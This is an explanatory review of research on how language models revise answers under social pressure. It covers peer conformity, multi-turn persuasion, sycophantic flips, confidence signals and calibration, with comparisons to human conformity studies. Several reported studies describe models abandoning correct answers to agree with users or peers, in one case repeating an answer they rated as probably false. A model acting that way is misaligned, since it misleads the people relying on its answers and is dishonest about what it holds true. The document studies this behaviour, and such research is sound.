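Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured harmful and beneficial revision in the same experiment in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, read the answers of six invented peers, and answered again. The peers gave their answers without explanation. They were either all right, all wrong with the same answer, or split, with three right and three each choosing a different wrong option.

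| Model | Right answers abandoned, mixed peers | Right answers abandoned, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

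Compared with a mixed group, peers who were unanimously wrong raised harmful revision by 47 points, while peers who were unanimously right raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They offer two possible reasons. A model may need an explanation to solve a question it missed, and the questions it missed were probably harder.

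The choice of baseline also contributes to the gap. In the mixed group, the right answer had three votes, so unanimity added three more. Each wrong answer had one vote, so unanimity added five and removed all three votes for the right answer. Comparing only the unanimous groups narrows the gap to 63% against 52%. The average also combines models that behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group nearly every time, right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored it.

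A study with real peers found the opposite imbalance. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer each question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers. They compared copies that were right at first with copies that were wrong but had at least one peer that was right, and adjusted for how many peers shared the copy's first answer. In this comparison, beneficial changes towards a peer's answer were about 9 points more common than harmful ones. However, about half of the copies that were wrong and kept their answer when simply asked to reconsider had no peer with the right answer. How much a model gains from seeing a group's answers therefore depends heavily on how often the right answer is among them.

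### Experts, friends and other models

The source of an opinion matters too. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*) gave four models yes/no questions and told them that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, regardless of its supposed source. When nine experts were wrong, the models followed them on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions and 63.9% of moral ones. When nine language models were wrong, the figures were 16.0% and 38.7%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

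These opinions came with the question, so they influenced the models' first answers and did not challenge existing ones. On the reading questions, the models were wrong 10 to 12% of the time when the prompt mentioned nobody's opinion, so including the wrong opinions of nine language models raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

A reasonable person taking advice would be expected to defer more to experts than to language models. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj measured how far the prompt moved the log-odds of the suggested answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities). Nine wrong experts moved it by 7.97 on average, and nine wrong language models moved it by 3.70. Under Bayes' rule, the first shift would be appropriate if the nine advisers were independent and each right about 71% of the time, and the second if they were each right about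 60% of the time. Neither assumption is absurd, but both were false in this experiment, and the model had no way to detect this.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models then changed their original answer on only 4 to 13% of questions, depending on the type of question and whether the human was a friend or an expert. When they switched after hearing from an expert, they sided with the expert in 81 to 95% of cases.

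### An Asch-style test on recent models

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after others had unanimously given a wrong answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted this design for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in the missing word in each of ten sentences 100 times, to establish which words it favoured and how strongly. It then chose from two candidate words and two fillers, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the candidate it chose less often.

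When the model had written both words itself, one participant who preferred the less popular word raised its share of the model's choices by 22 points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, Claude Opus 5.5 moved least, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved most, by 73. Ten participants raised the share by 30 points when they preferred a word that the model had never written but that meant nearly the same. The share did not change if their word gave the sentence a very different meaning.

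The largest shifts are hard to count as errors. When two words both fit a gap, choosing the one that everyone else prefers costs nothing. The word with the wrong meaning is the closest equivalent of Asch's wrong line, and there the models held firm. Repeated sampling also has an advantage that most of the other experiments lack. Many of them record only the model's most likely reply, so a model that would switch in 20% of conversations can appear never to switch, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*

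### Persuasion over several turns

Real disagreements often last longer than one exchange. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) sent six models up to four persuasive messages in favour of a false answer. The 1,236 yes/no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. After each message, the researchers asked the question again without adding this exchange to the conversation, to detect a change even if the model's reply had seemed to reject the message.

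GPT-4o-mini avoided changing a right answer to a wrong one on 84.0% of general knowledge questions but only 42.9% of medical questions. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, did so on 4.3% and 1.5%, and over 80% of its changes came after the first message. Larger models were not always more resistant. Averaged over the three subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted on 49.3% of questions and the 72-billion-parameter version on 32.5%.

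Huang and colleagues then had the models state their confidence during the conversation. They expected this to help the models resist persuasion, since psychologists have found that people resist better when they are clear about an attitude and sure it is correct. Instead, the models abandoned their answers sooner. This complicates the measurement of belief revision in general, because asking a model for its confidence may change how much it revises.

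Further training on examples of failed resistance raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. Since the persuasive messages argued for falsehoods, a high score does not show that a model would still accept a true correction.

### Models that hardly flip

Some models give way much less, including o3-mini, which was also one of Prasad and Nguyen's debaters. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to the question itself, in the form "I think the answer might be…". When told to reason step by step, o3-mini adopted the suggestion on only 1.3% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. The rate rose to 11.6% when the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor", and to 21.8% when the prompt also asked for an answer without explanation.

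Step-by-step reasoning made most of the six models that Feng and colleagues tested less likely to give up right answers. With the professor's suggestion, Qwen-2.5-7B gave up 83.9% of its right answers without this reasoning and 20.7% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. With the user's own suggestion, it gave up 17.2% of its right answers when it reasoned step by step, compared with 8.1% when it didn't.

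Newer models vary just as widely. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 240 short moral stories. Each model judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly, then judged again after the user pushed back in a single line. Claude Opus 5 did not move, whether the user stated the opposite opinion or merely questioned the verdict. An opposing opinion raised the flip rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points and that of GPT-5 mini by 38.1. The claim that language models in general give in to disagreement is therefore too broad, as is the claim that progress has solved the problem.

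### Answers that change without a challenge

A model may change its answer when someone just asks again. Hao and colleagues tested this on the questions on which their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answer, 37% of answers changed. When they showed it the other copies' answers, 47% changed, and when they added the reasoning, 51% did. A researcher who saw only the 47% would attribute to the other copies' influence many changes that would have happened without it.

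To isolate the effect of the peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the copies that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Of these, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer. Even this figure may be somewhat high, because a copy that kept its answer once might have changed it on another attempt. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to two identical first requests 22.4% of the time.

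Hao and colleagues selected questions on which copies of one model already disagreed, so the 37% is not typical of all questions. The rate also varies by model; on the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when only asked to reconsider, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. An instruction to reconsider is itself a mild challenge. On the science questions, 16.7% of answers changed when the model was asked to reconsider, compared with 8.8% when it was neutrally asked for the answer again.

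Neither Laban and colleagues nor Nikeghbal and colleagues report such a baseline, so their results do not show how much of the 46% or the 97.3% the challenge caused. Re-asking alone cannot explain all of the early results, however. "Are you sure?" and "I don't think so, are you sure?" both prompt a second answer, but the second wording produced 30 points more flips.

Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once, as a baseline, with only that line deleted. They then subtracted the second flip rate from the first. The figures above for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 mini are these differences, so models do change their answers in response to disagreement itself, not only because they get a second chance to answer.

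### Objections that name a rival answer

Experiments also differ in whether the challenger proposes a rival answer. SycEval, a test of sycophancy, reported that models caved more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. But at the two mildest of the four strengths of objection, only the earlier objection named a rival answer. Gupta and colleagues added one to the later objection and tested that objection with and without it on three small open models. Naming the rival answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both the earlier and later objections named it, the later one caused more caving in three of five comparisons.

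Part of this increase is expected, because a model that has not been shown the rival answer can match it only by chance. Such a model may have abandoned its own answer just as often but switched to something other than the rival. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model adopts the suggested answer, which it counts as a flip, and how often a model abandons a right answer for any other.

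Other evidence suggests that bare objections are weaker for some models but not for others. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a bare objection produced the lowest flip rate of four conditions for Mistral-7B (10.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (0.8%). For Llama-3.1-8B, it produced a flip rate of 38.6%, slightly higher than the 32.8% for a stated wrong opinion.

Huang and Zhang found that models rank quite differently under the two kinds of objection. The table gives the increase in flips on the moral stories, in percentage points, for four of the models they tested.

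| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the verdict, without stating one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. Yet there were only two possible verdicts, so disputing one implied the other. The models were therefore responding to how the user objected as well as to which answer the objection favoured. Huang and Zhang caution that the opinions they tested differed from the disputes in stated confidence as well as in naming a verdict.

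Even the instruction about how to format the reply can affect how often a model caves. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, caving rose by 19 percentage points in one small model and fell by 8 in another. The exact sizes are uncertain with so few questions, but the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

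### How close the model was to another answer

Whether a model flips also depends on how strongly it favoured its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages* measures this as the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. A suggestion can cause a flip only if it raises the suggested answer's log-probability, relative to that of the model's own answer, by at least that gap. If the model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested answer 30%, the suggestion has to double the odds of the suggested answer against the first, whereas at 90% and 3% it has to multiply those odds by 30.

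An objection could therefore shift two models by the same amount and still produce very different flip rates, because one model was less sure to begin with. Huang and Zhang saw this effect on their moral stories. They had each model judge each story 21 times before any challenge. The increase in flip rate was about 40 points larger on stories where these judgements were clearly divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. Even when all 21 judgements agreed, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points.

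### Flips that follow reasons

The most important objection to the flip rate is that changing an answer may be right. Moral stories cannot be used to determine when a change is right, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems in which a short program updates two counters over many rounds. Two Anthropic models changed their answers under pressure for very different reasons.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem when challenged. Its second replies contained visible calculations 15% of the time without an objection, and 70 to 91% of the time under four of the six civil objections. Most of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the objection led Sonnet to give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and it gave up right answers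 more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A plain flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

Including written working in a reply can also make a model less likely to abandon its answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's first reply on some problems with a complete, correct derivation. Sonnet then abandoned the right answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often with an objection than without one, compared with 17 to 32 points when the reply contained just the result. A derivation with a planted error also made Sonnet less likely to give up a wrong answer in response to some objections, although it still corrected the error in many cases. When Huang and Zhang repeated the test on new problems, the benefit of correct derivations was uncertain.

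A model that responds to reasons does not necessarily improve its answers. In 487 cases in Hao and colleagues' experiment, a copy of GPT-4o kept its answer when it saw only its peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer when it could also read their reasoning. It moved from wrong to right in 30% of these cases, from right to wrong in 34%, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. When Qu and colleagues asked their models to reflect before settling on a final answer, the models became less likely to change their answers at all.

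### The missing human comparison

None of these studies gave people the same challenge as the models. The people who took part compared replies in Sharma and colleagues' study and checked an automatic grader in Gupta and colleagues' study. The experiments can therefore show that a model yields too easily when judged against the correct answer, but not that it yields more easily than a person would.

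Laban and colleagues cite research on human test-takers, who usually gain from reconsidering and changing their answers. In one study, 99% of dental students raised their scores this way. But students reviewing an exam choose which answers to change, whereas the models in the FlipFlop experiment faced an objection to every answer they gave. Laban and colleagues also cite an experiment with children that is closer to the models' situation. A neutral question about an answer could prompt a child to change it, depending partly on how knowledgeable the questioner seemed.

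## The view that no single measure captures what either believes

The first two views rest largely on different measures. Prasad and Nguyen measured confidence and found that it rose under opposition, while most research on sycophancy counts changed answers. Both findings could be true of the same model, because its answer, its stated confidence and its token probabilities can each change without the others. People can also say one thing and think another. On the third view, researchers have to choose a measure before they can say whether a person or a model revises its beliefs.

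### Separating the objection from the rival answer

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) argues in detail that this view holds for language models. Tran divides a user's follow-up into what the user does (asks again, agrees or objects) and any answer the user supplies. "You're wrong, it's a precious stone" contains an objection and a rival answer, while "I think it's a precious stone" contains only the answer. Tran put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and continued each conversation in several ways. The model's first answer was right on 119 questions and wrong on 81.

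| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 |
| Objects, without another answer | 71 | 12 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

Tran concludes that the supplied answer does the work and the objection does almost none. This holds for corrections. Stating the right answer fixed 57 errors without an objection and 65 with one, while an objection alone fixed 12. (The right answers apparently lost in the "objects and states the right answer" row are mostly mistakes by the automatic scorer.)

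The conclusion fits harmful revisions less well. An objection alone led the model to abandon 71 right answers, and a wrong answer alone led it to abandon 77. The objection gave the model no other answer to adopt, and Tran compares its effect to added randomness. When an objection was added to a wrong answer, the model abandoned only 30 right answers, which is odd if objections work by adding pressure.

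Models also do more than copy what the user supplies. When the user objected to its answers on the same trivia questions, the model Phi-4 corrected 50 of about 60 errors if the user gave the right answer, but abandoned only 8 of about 140 right answers if the user gave a wrong one. Phi-4 seems to have recognised many right answers that it had failed to produce, although some of the user's wrong answers may have been implausible.

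### Whether errors persist

Tran also tested how persistent the 81 wrong answers were. Asking repeatedly, up to the tenth turn, corrected three of them, and asking the question in a fresh chat corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had answered wrong but also on 62% of those it had answered right. Supplying the right answer at the third turn corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. In two follow-up studies on four models, with the methods fixed in advance, messages that didn't supply an answer each corrected less than 15% of such errors under the main scoring method.

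A user who doesn't know the answer cannot supply it, so Tran gave the models a sentence retrieved from a relevant document. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76% of persistent errors in the four models. Sentences that lacked it corrected 2 to 12% and made the models abandon 22 to 70% of the right answers they had previously kept.

These tests show that errors persist, but not whether a changed answer does. Tran did not check whether a model that had adopted the user's answer would still give it several turns later. The change should not carry over to a new chat, because a conversation does not alter the model itself and the new chat doesn't include the user's message unless the product stores it.

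### Four signals from one conversation

For four of these messages, Tran tracked four signals of Qwen2.5-7B's confidence. The first was its stated confidence. The second was the likelihood of its answer, an average of the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. The third, called P(True), was the probability it gave to "true" when Tran asked whether its answer was true. The fourth was the estimate from a probe, a simple statistical model that uses the language model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right. Tran fitted the probe to the first answers and applied it unchanged to the second ones. The table gives the average change in each signal, in percentage points.

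| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −10 | +14 | +15 | +0.7 |
| Agrees | −10 | +14 | +15 | +0.2 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −3 | −25.8 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −15 | +9 | +17 | −0.3 |

Suppose the model answers that absinthe is a liqueur, with a stated confidence of 60%, a likelihood of 0.70 and a P(True) of 0.75. The user asks it to answer again, and it gives the same answer. If the signals change by the averages in the first row, stated confidence drops to 50%, likelihood rises to 0.84 and P(True) hardly changes.

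Flip counts and P(True) show no revision. The model's stated confidence in a right answer falls after a mere request, much as the second view predicts, while the likelihood it assigns to that answer rises, as the first view predicts. If the user makes this request after every answer, a Bayesian would not revise at all. By that standard, the same exchange shows a correct response when measured by flips or P(True), too much doubt when measured by stated confidence, and too much confidence when measured by likelihood.

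The measures disagree partly for mundane reasons. An answer's likelihood can rise through repetition alone, because an answer already in the conversation is easier to predict. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when the user agreed with it, which suggests that the extra turn contributed more to the fall than evidence did.

In the 30 cases where the model gave up a right answer after the user objected and supplied a wrong one, P(True) fell by 85 points on average. Since P(True) cannot start above 100%, it must have ended at an average of 15% or less, so the model was repeating the user's answer while giving it little chance of being true. When the model instead switched from a wrong answer to the right one that the user supplied, P(True) rose by 15 points. A flip count treats both kinds of switch as changes of mind, although only the second looks like persuasion.

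The probe differed from the other measures, rising by 38 points on errors that the model repeated when asked again and by 64 points when the user's correction led the model to the right answer. Tran therefore interprets a rise as a sign that the model will keep an answer, not that the answer is true. This result is fragile, because when Tran tested the probe on questions it had not been fitted to, the rise on repeated errors held up clearly for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

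Most of Tran's other findings are exploratory too. Before the first experiment, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the drop after all four messages, whereas Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four. The models were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters. The exact pattern in the table may therefore not recur elsewhere, though the signals also disagreed in the other models Tran checked.

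### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may not follow the evidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it is closer to the model's readiness to stand by an answer. The experiment adapts studies in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for its reward or gives up and starts again. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or abstain, a decision it had not been told about when it gave its rating.

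Kumaran then compared how well token probabilities and stated confidence each predicted the decision and whether the answer was right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. In four models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80 at predicting correctness, and stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. Across all the experiments, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average at predicting the decision than at predicting correctness, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

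This gap could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below 60%, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly and correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to abstain, with a median score of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed from token probabilities what they shared with stated confidence, the remainder still predicted correctness, with a median score of 0.69.

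The rating and the decision agreed most closely, but models gave both after rereading their answer in a new prompt, while the token probabilities came from the moment of answering. Some of the agreement may come from this shared format rather than from a general readiness to commit.

Kumaran also looked for a cause inside Gemma 4 by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Kumaran averaged the activity just after the model's answer over 100 answers with high stated confidence, then subtracted the same average for 100 answers with low stated confidence. This gave a direction from low to high stated confidence. Kumaran removed the part of this direction that overlapped with a similar one for token probabilities, and applied the rest on 200 other questions as the model decided whether to abstain.

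Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The result supports a causal link between whatever underlies the model's stated confidence and its decision to abstain, though Kumaran does not claim that the confidence rating itself causes the decision. Steering along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so its willingness to answer depends on more than one signal.

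In models that reason before answering, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness, in 15 of 16 comparisons. But the contrast with token probabilities was less clear. Such a model has usually settled on its final answer before giving it, so the probability of that one token is a poor measure of earlier doubts. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. This qualifies the general finding, which Steyvers and Peters report, that token-based measures separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

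A challenge from a user can change which measure is best, and Kumaran's experiment did not include one. In Tran's experiment, likelihood separated right answers from wrong ones well (0.85) before the user objected and supplied a wrong answer, while stated confidence barely did (0.56). After the objection, likelihood scored 0.63 and stated confidence 0.73. P(True) scored about 0.86 both times. Token probabilities may therefore be a good guide to a model's first answer but a poor guide to what it says under pressure, unless the researcher asks the model directly whether the answer is true and measures the probabilities of its reply, as P(True) does.

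### Going along in public

Psychologists met a similar problem in people decades earlier. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard objected that researchers were treating every group effect as one kind of influence. They distinguished normative influence, which leads people to conform to what others expect, from informational influence, which leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. People under normative influence may say things they do not believe, whereas informational influence normally produces private acceptance, which OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming* defines as a real change of opinion.

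In Deutsch and Gerard's version of Asch's line-judging test, each student faced a unanimous wrong answer 24 times. Students who sat with the group and answered aloud made an average of 7.1 errors in the group's direction, compared with 5.9 for those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Privacy thus reduced conformity by about a sixth, though each condition had only 13 students. The real effect may be larger, because many students behind partitions did not realise that the others could not identify them.

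People judging such lines alone make far less than one error on average, so most of the influence remained when the students answered privately. Deutsch and Gerard attribute what remained to informational influence. A student could reasonably think that three other people who could also see the lines might be right.

But even private answers can be insincere. In another condition, students again answered behind partitions, but Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Students made 12.5 errors on average, about twice as many as without the prize, even though following the others' wrong answers could only hurt their group's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the other members.

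Recording a first answer also changed the result. Students behind partitions made 3.9 errors if they first wrote their judgement on a pad that they wiped clean each time, and 1.4 if they wrote it on paper. Researchers need a first answer to measure a change, but asking people for one can make them less likely to change it. Asch's participants gave no answer before hearing the group, so he measured agreement with a wrong majority, not flips in the strict sense.

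Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, interviewed his participants to find out why they had erred. Many of those who yielded had contradicted what they clearly saw, often because they could not bear to stand out. Others decided that their eyesight or judgement must be at fault. One said he had tried "to shrink the line mentally". A very few insisted that every answer they gave had looked right to them. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports that Asch called these reactions distortions of action, judgement and perception respectively.

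Asch explained the experiment to participants who had yielded to the group at least six times, then showed them the lines again, and they all matched them correctly. Whether these participants changed their answers therefore depends on whether one counts what they said in front of the group or what they said afterwards. The retest does not show that they had disbelieved the group at the time, since by then they knew that the majority had been following instructions.

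People's own reports also cannot establish what they believed. Asch asked 58 participants how often they had given the group's answer against their own first choice, and on average they reported four fewer than they had given. Some who had yielded ten or more times reported only one or two. Asch thought most of them were unwilling to admit how often they had yielded. A participant who was unsure from the start could also have honestly left some answers out, because he had no first choice to go against.

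Tran's 30 lost answers look much like distortion of action, because the model repeated an answer that it rated as probably false. But the resemblance is only in behaviour, and P(True) is itself a reply to a prompt rather than direct access to a private opinion. Researchers also lack a clean way to question a model in private. A person who leaves the room escapes the others' pressure but remembers what they said, whereas a fresh chat removes both the pressure and the information. If the model returns to its first answer in a fresh chat, a researcher cannot tell whether it had only gone along with the user or had been persuaded by evidence it no longer has.

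### Why the answer still matters

The obvious reply is that users act on answers. Someone who wrongly objects that absinthe is a precious stone ends up misinformed if the model agrees. The model would have given its own reply a low P(True), but she never sees that number. For her, the flip rate measures the harm directly, and the model's internal signals matter only if a developer uses them to prevent that harm. Tran's results suggest that a warning based on P(True) could help, since P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones after the user had misled the model. A warning based on stated confidence would have worked less well.

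Even when measures disagree, researchers can use each one to compare people with models. They can compare people's flips with models' flips after the same challenge, and people's stated confidence with models'. Token probabilities have no exact human counterpart, but the consistency of a model's repeated answers may have one. Steyvers and Peters cite a theory that people's feeling of certainty comes from the consistency of the answers that occur to them.

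This reply works as long as the measure and the setting match. If people answer privately while a model answers the user who has just objected, the people have less reason to go along, and a difference in flip rates may reflect only that. Comparing stated confidence is also difficult, since Kumaran's results suggest that a model's percentage may partly express readiness to commit, and people's reports can also serve purposes other than accuracy. A person and a model could therefore report the same percentage without holding the same belief.

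## Whether people and models are overconfident on the same questions

Someone who starts out too confident can look stubborn even if she revises correctly, so a fair comparison of people and models has to start with how well calibrated each is before anyone objects. Psychologists have decades of evidence on people's calibration. In the studies that Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed, participants typically answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right, and they were usually overconfident.

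Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people are underconfident on easy questions and become more overconfident as questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the explanations psychologists have since offered for this hard-easy effect and tests whether models show it too.

### How much the choice of questions explains

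Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that researchers produce part of the measured overconfidence through the questions they choose. Suppose a country's capital is its largest city in 80% of cases. Someone who knows only this can reasonably be 80% sure that any given capital is the largest city. But a quiz writer looking for surprising cases will include countries such as Turkey, Brazil and Australia, where the capital is not the largest city. Someone taking that quiz might be right 50% of the time and look overconfident by 30 percentage points, even though 80% confidence was appropriate for countries in general.

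Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgements can make them look overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. For example, someone might have a 75% chance of being right on every question but, at random, report 65% confidence half the time and 85% the other half. She would get 75% right in both groups, so she would look 10 points overconfident when she says 85% and 10 points underconfident when she says 65%, even though her average confidence matches her accuracy.

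Random error has a similar effect when researchers group questions by difficulty. If a person's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy quiz to 55% on a hard one, but she only partly senses the difference, her confidence might fall from 85% to 65%. She is then underconfident on the easy quiz and overconfident on the hard one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Michael and colleagues consider it the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. They add that it does not explain all overconfidence, because people often don't know that they are missing a relevant fact, so they don't allow for it.

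Questions that nobody picked for being tricky can help separate these explanations. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 502 Americans each predicted every National Football League game in one of ten weeks. Then, before the games were played, they estimated how many of their predictions would be right. On average they expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6% right. This supports Gigerenzer and Juslin, although people may be more modest about a total score than about each answer.

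### How models respond to difficulty

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. The models' confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, of which they solved 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident. In one of the six sets, the models rated answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them false, so their overconfidence there reflects how readily they believe others as much as how much they trust their own judgment.

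The most informative question set is LifeEval, which Michael and colleagues designed to vary only in difficulty. A model is given an American's sex and an age the person has reached, then guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true probability. The models estimated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%. No quiz writer chose these questions to be tricky, so trickiness cannot explain the hard-easy effect in models.

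The effect was much smaller in models that developers market as reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Michael and colleagues measured how many points overconfidence rose for each point by which the best achievable chance of success fell. A value of 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a value of 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its average confidence stayed close to 80% however hard the question was. Across all the LifeEval questions, the reasoning models' average confidence (53.5%) nearly matched their accuracy (54.2%), while the other models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 14 points.

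In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported that models' confidence is less sensitive to difficulty than people's. The hard-easy effect is a weak response of confidence to difficulty, so models should show it more strongly than people do. But the three models they tested, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models, and the LifeEval results suggest that reasoning models would have done better. Xu and colleagues also found that telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy.

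Asking for the confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt reduced the models' overconfidence and made their sensitivity to difficulty more like people's. This may be because giving an answer makes a model surer of it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when the user supplied them but as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's own.

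All of these results except the last clearly concern stated confidence, and token probabilities can behave differently. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model typically stated more than 80% confidence on 2,487 medical questions, whether its answer was right or wrong. The token probabilities were also very high on average, but they exceeded 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones, so they were more useful for detecting errors.

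### The same yes/no questions for people and models

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five models with several hundred people on the same questions. A program generated 10,000 yes/no questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For example, if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was influenced by Brautigan. These exact questions were probably not in the models' training data, so the models had to work out the answers.

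Sun and colleagues report that the models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percentage points, based on the confidence they stated in single answers. GPT-4o, for instance, was 94% confident and right 63% of the time. The people answered questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand for ambiguity. The table shows how the people and the models did on that subset.

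| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |

The hard-easy effect cannot explain the gap between people and GPT-4o, because both answered the same questions and got about as many right. It helps explain the differences among the models, though. Their confidence was nearly the same whatever their accuracy, so the least accurate model was the most overconfident. Overconfidence also depended on the choice of questions. On the full set of 10,000, o1 was right 73% of the time and 22 points overconfident. On the checked subset, its accuracy rose to 81% but its confidence rose by only a point, so its overconfidence fell by about a third.

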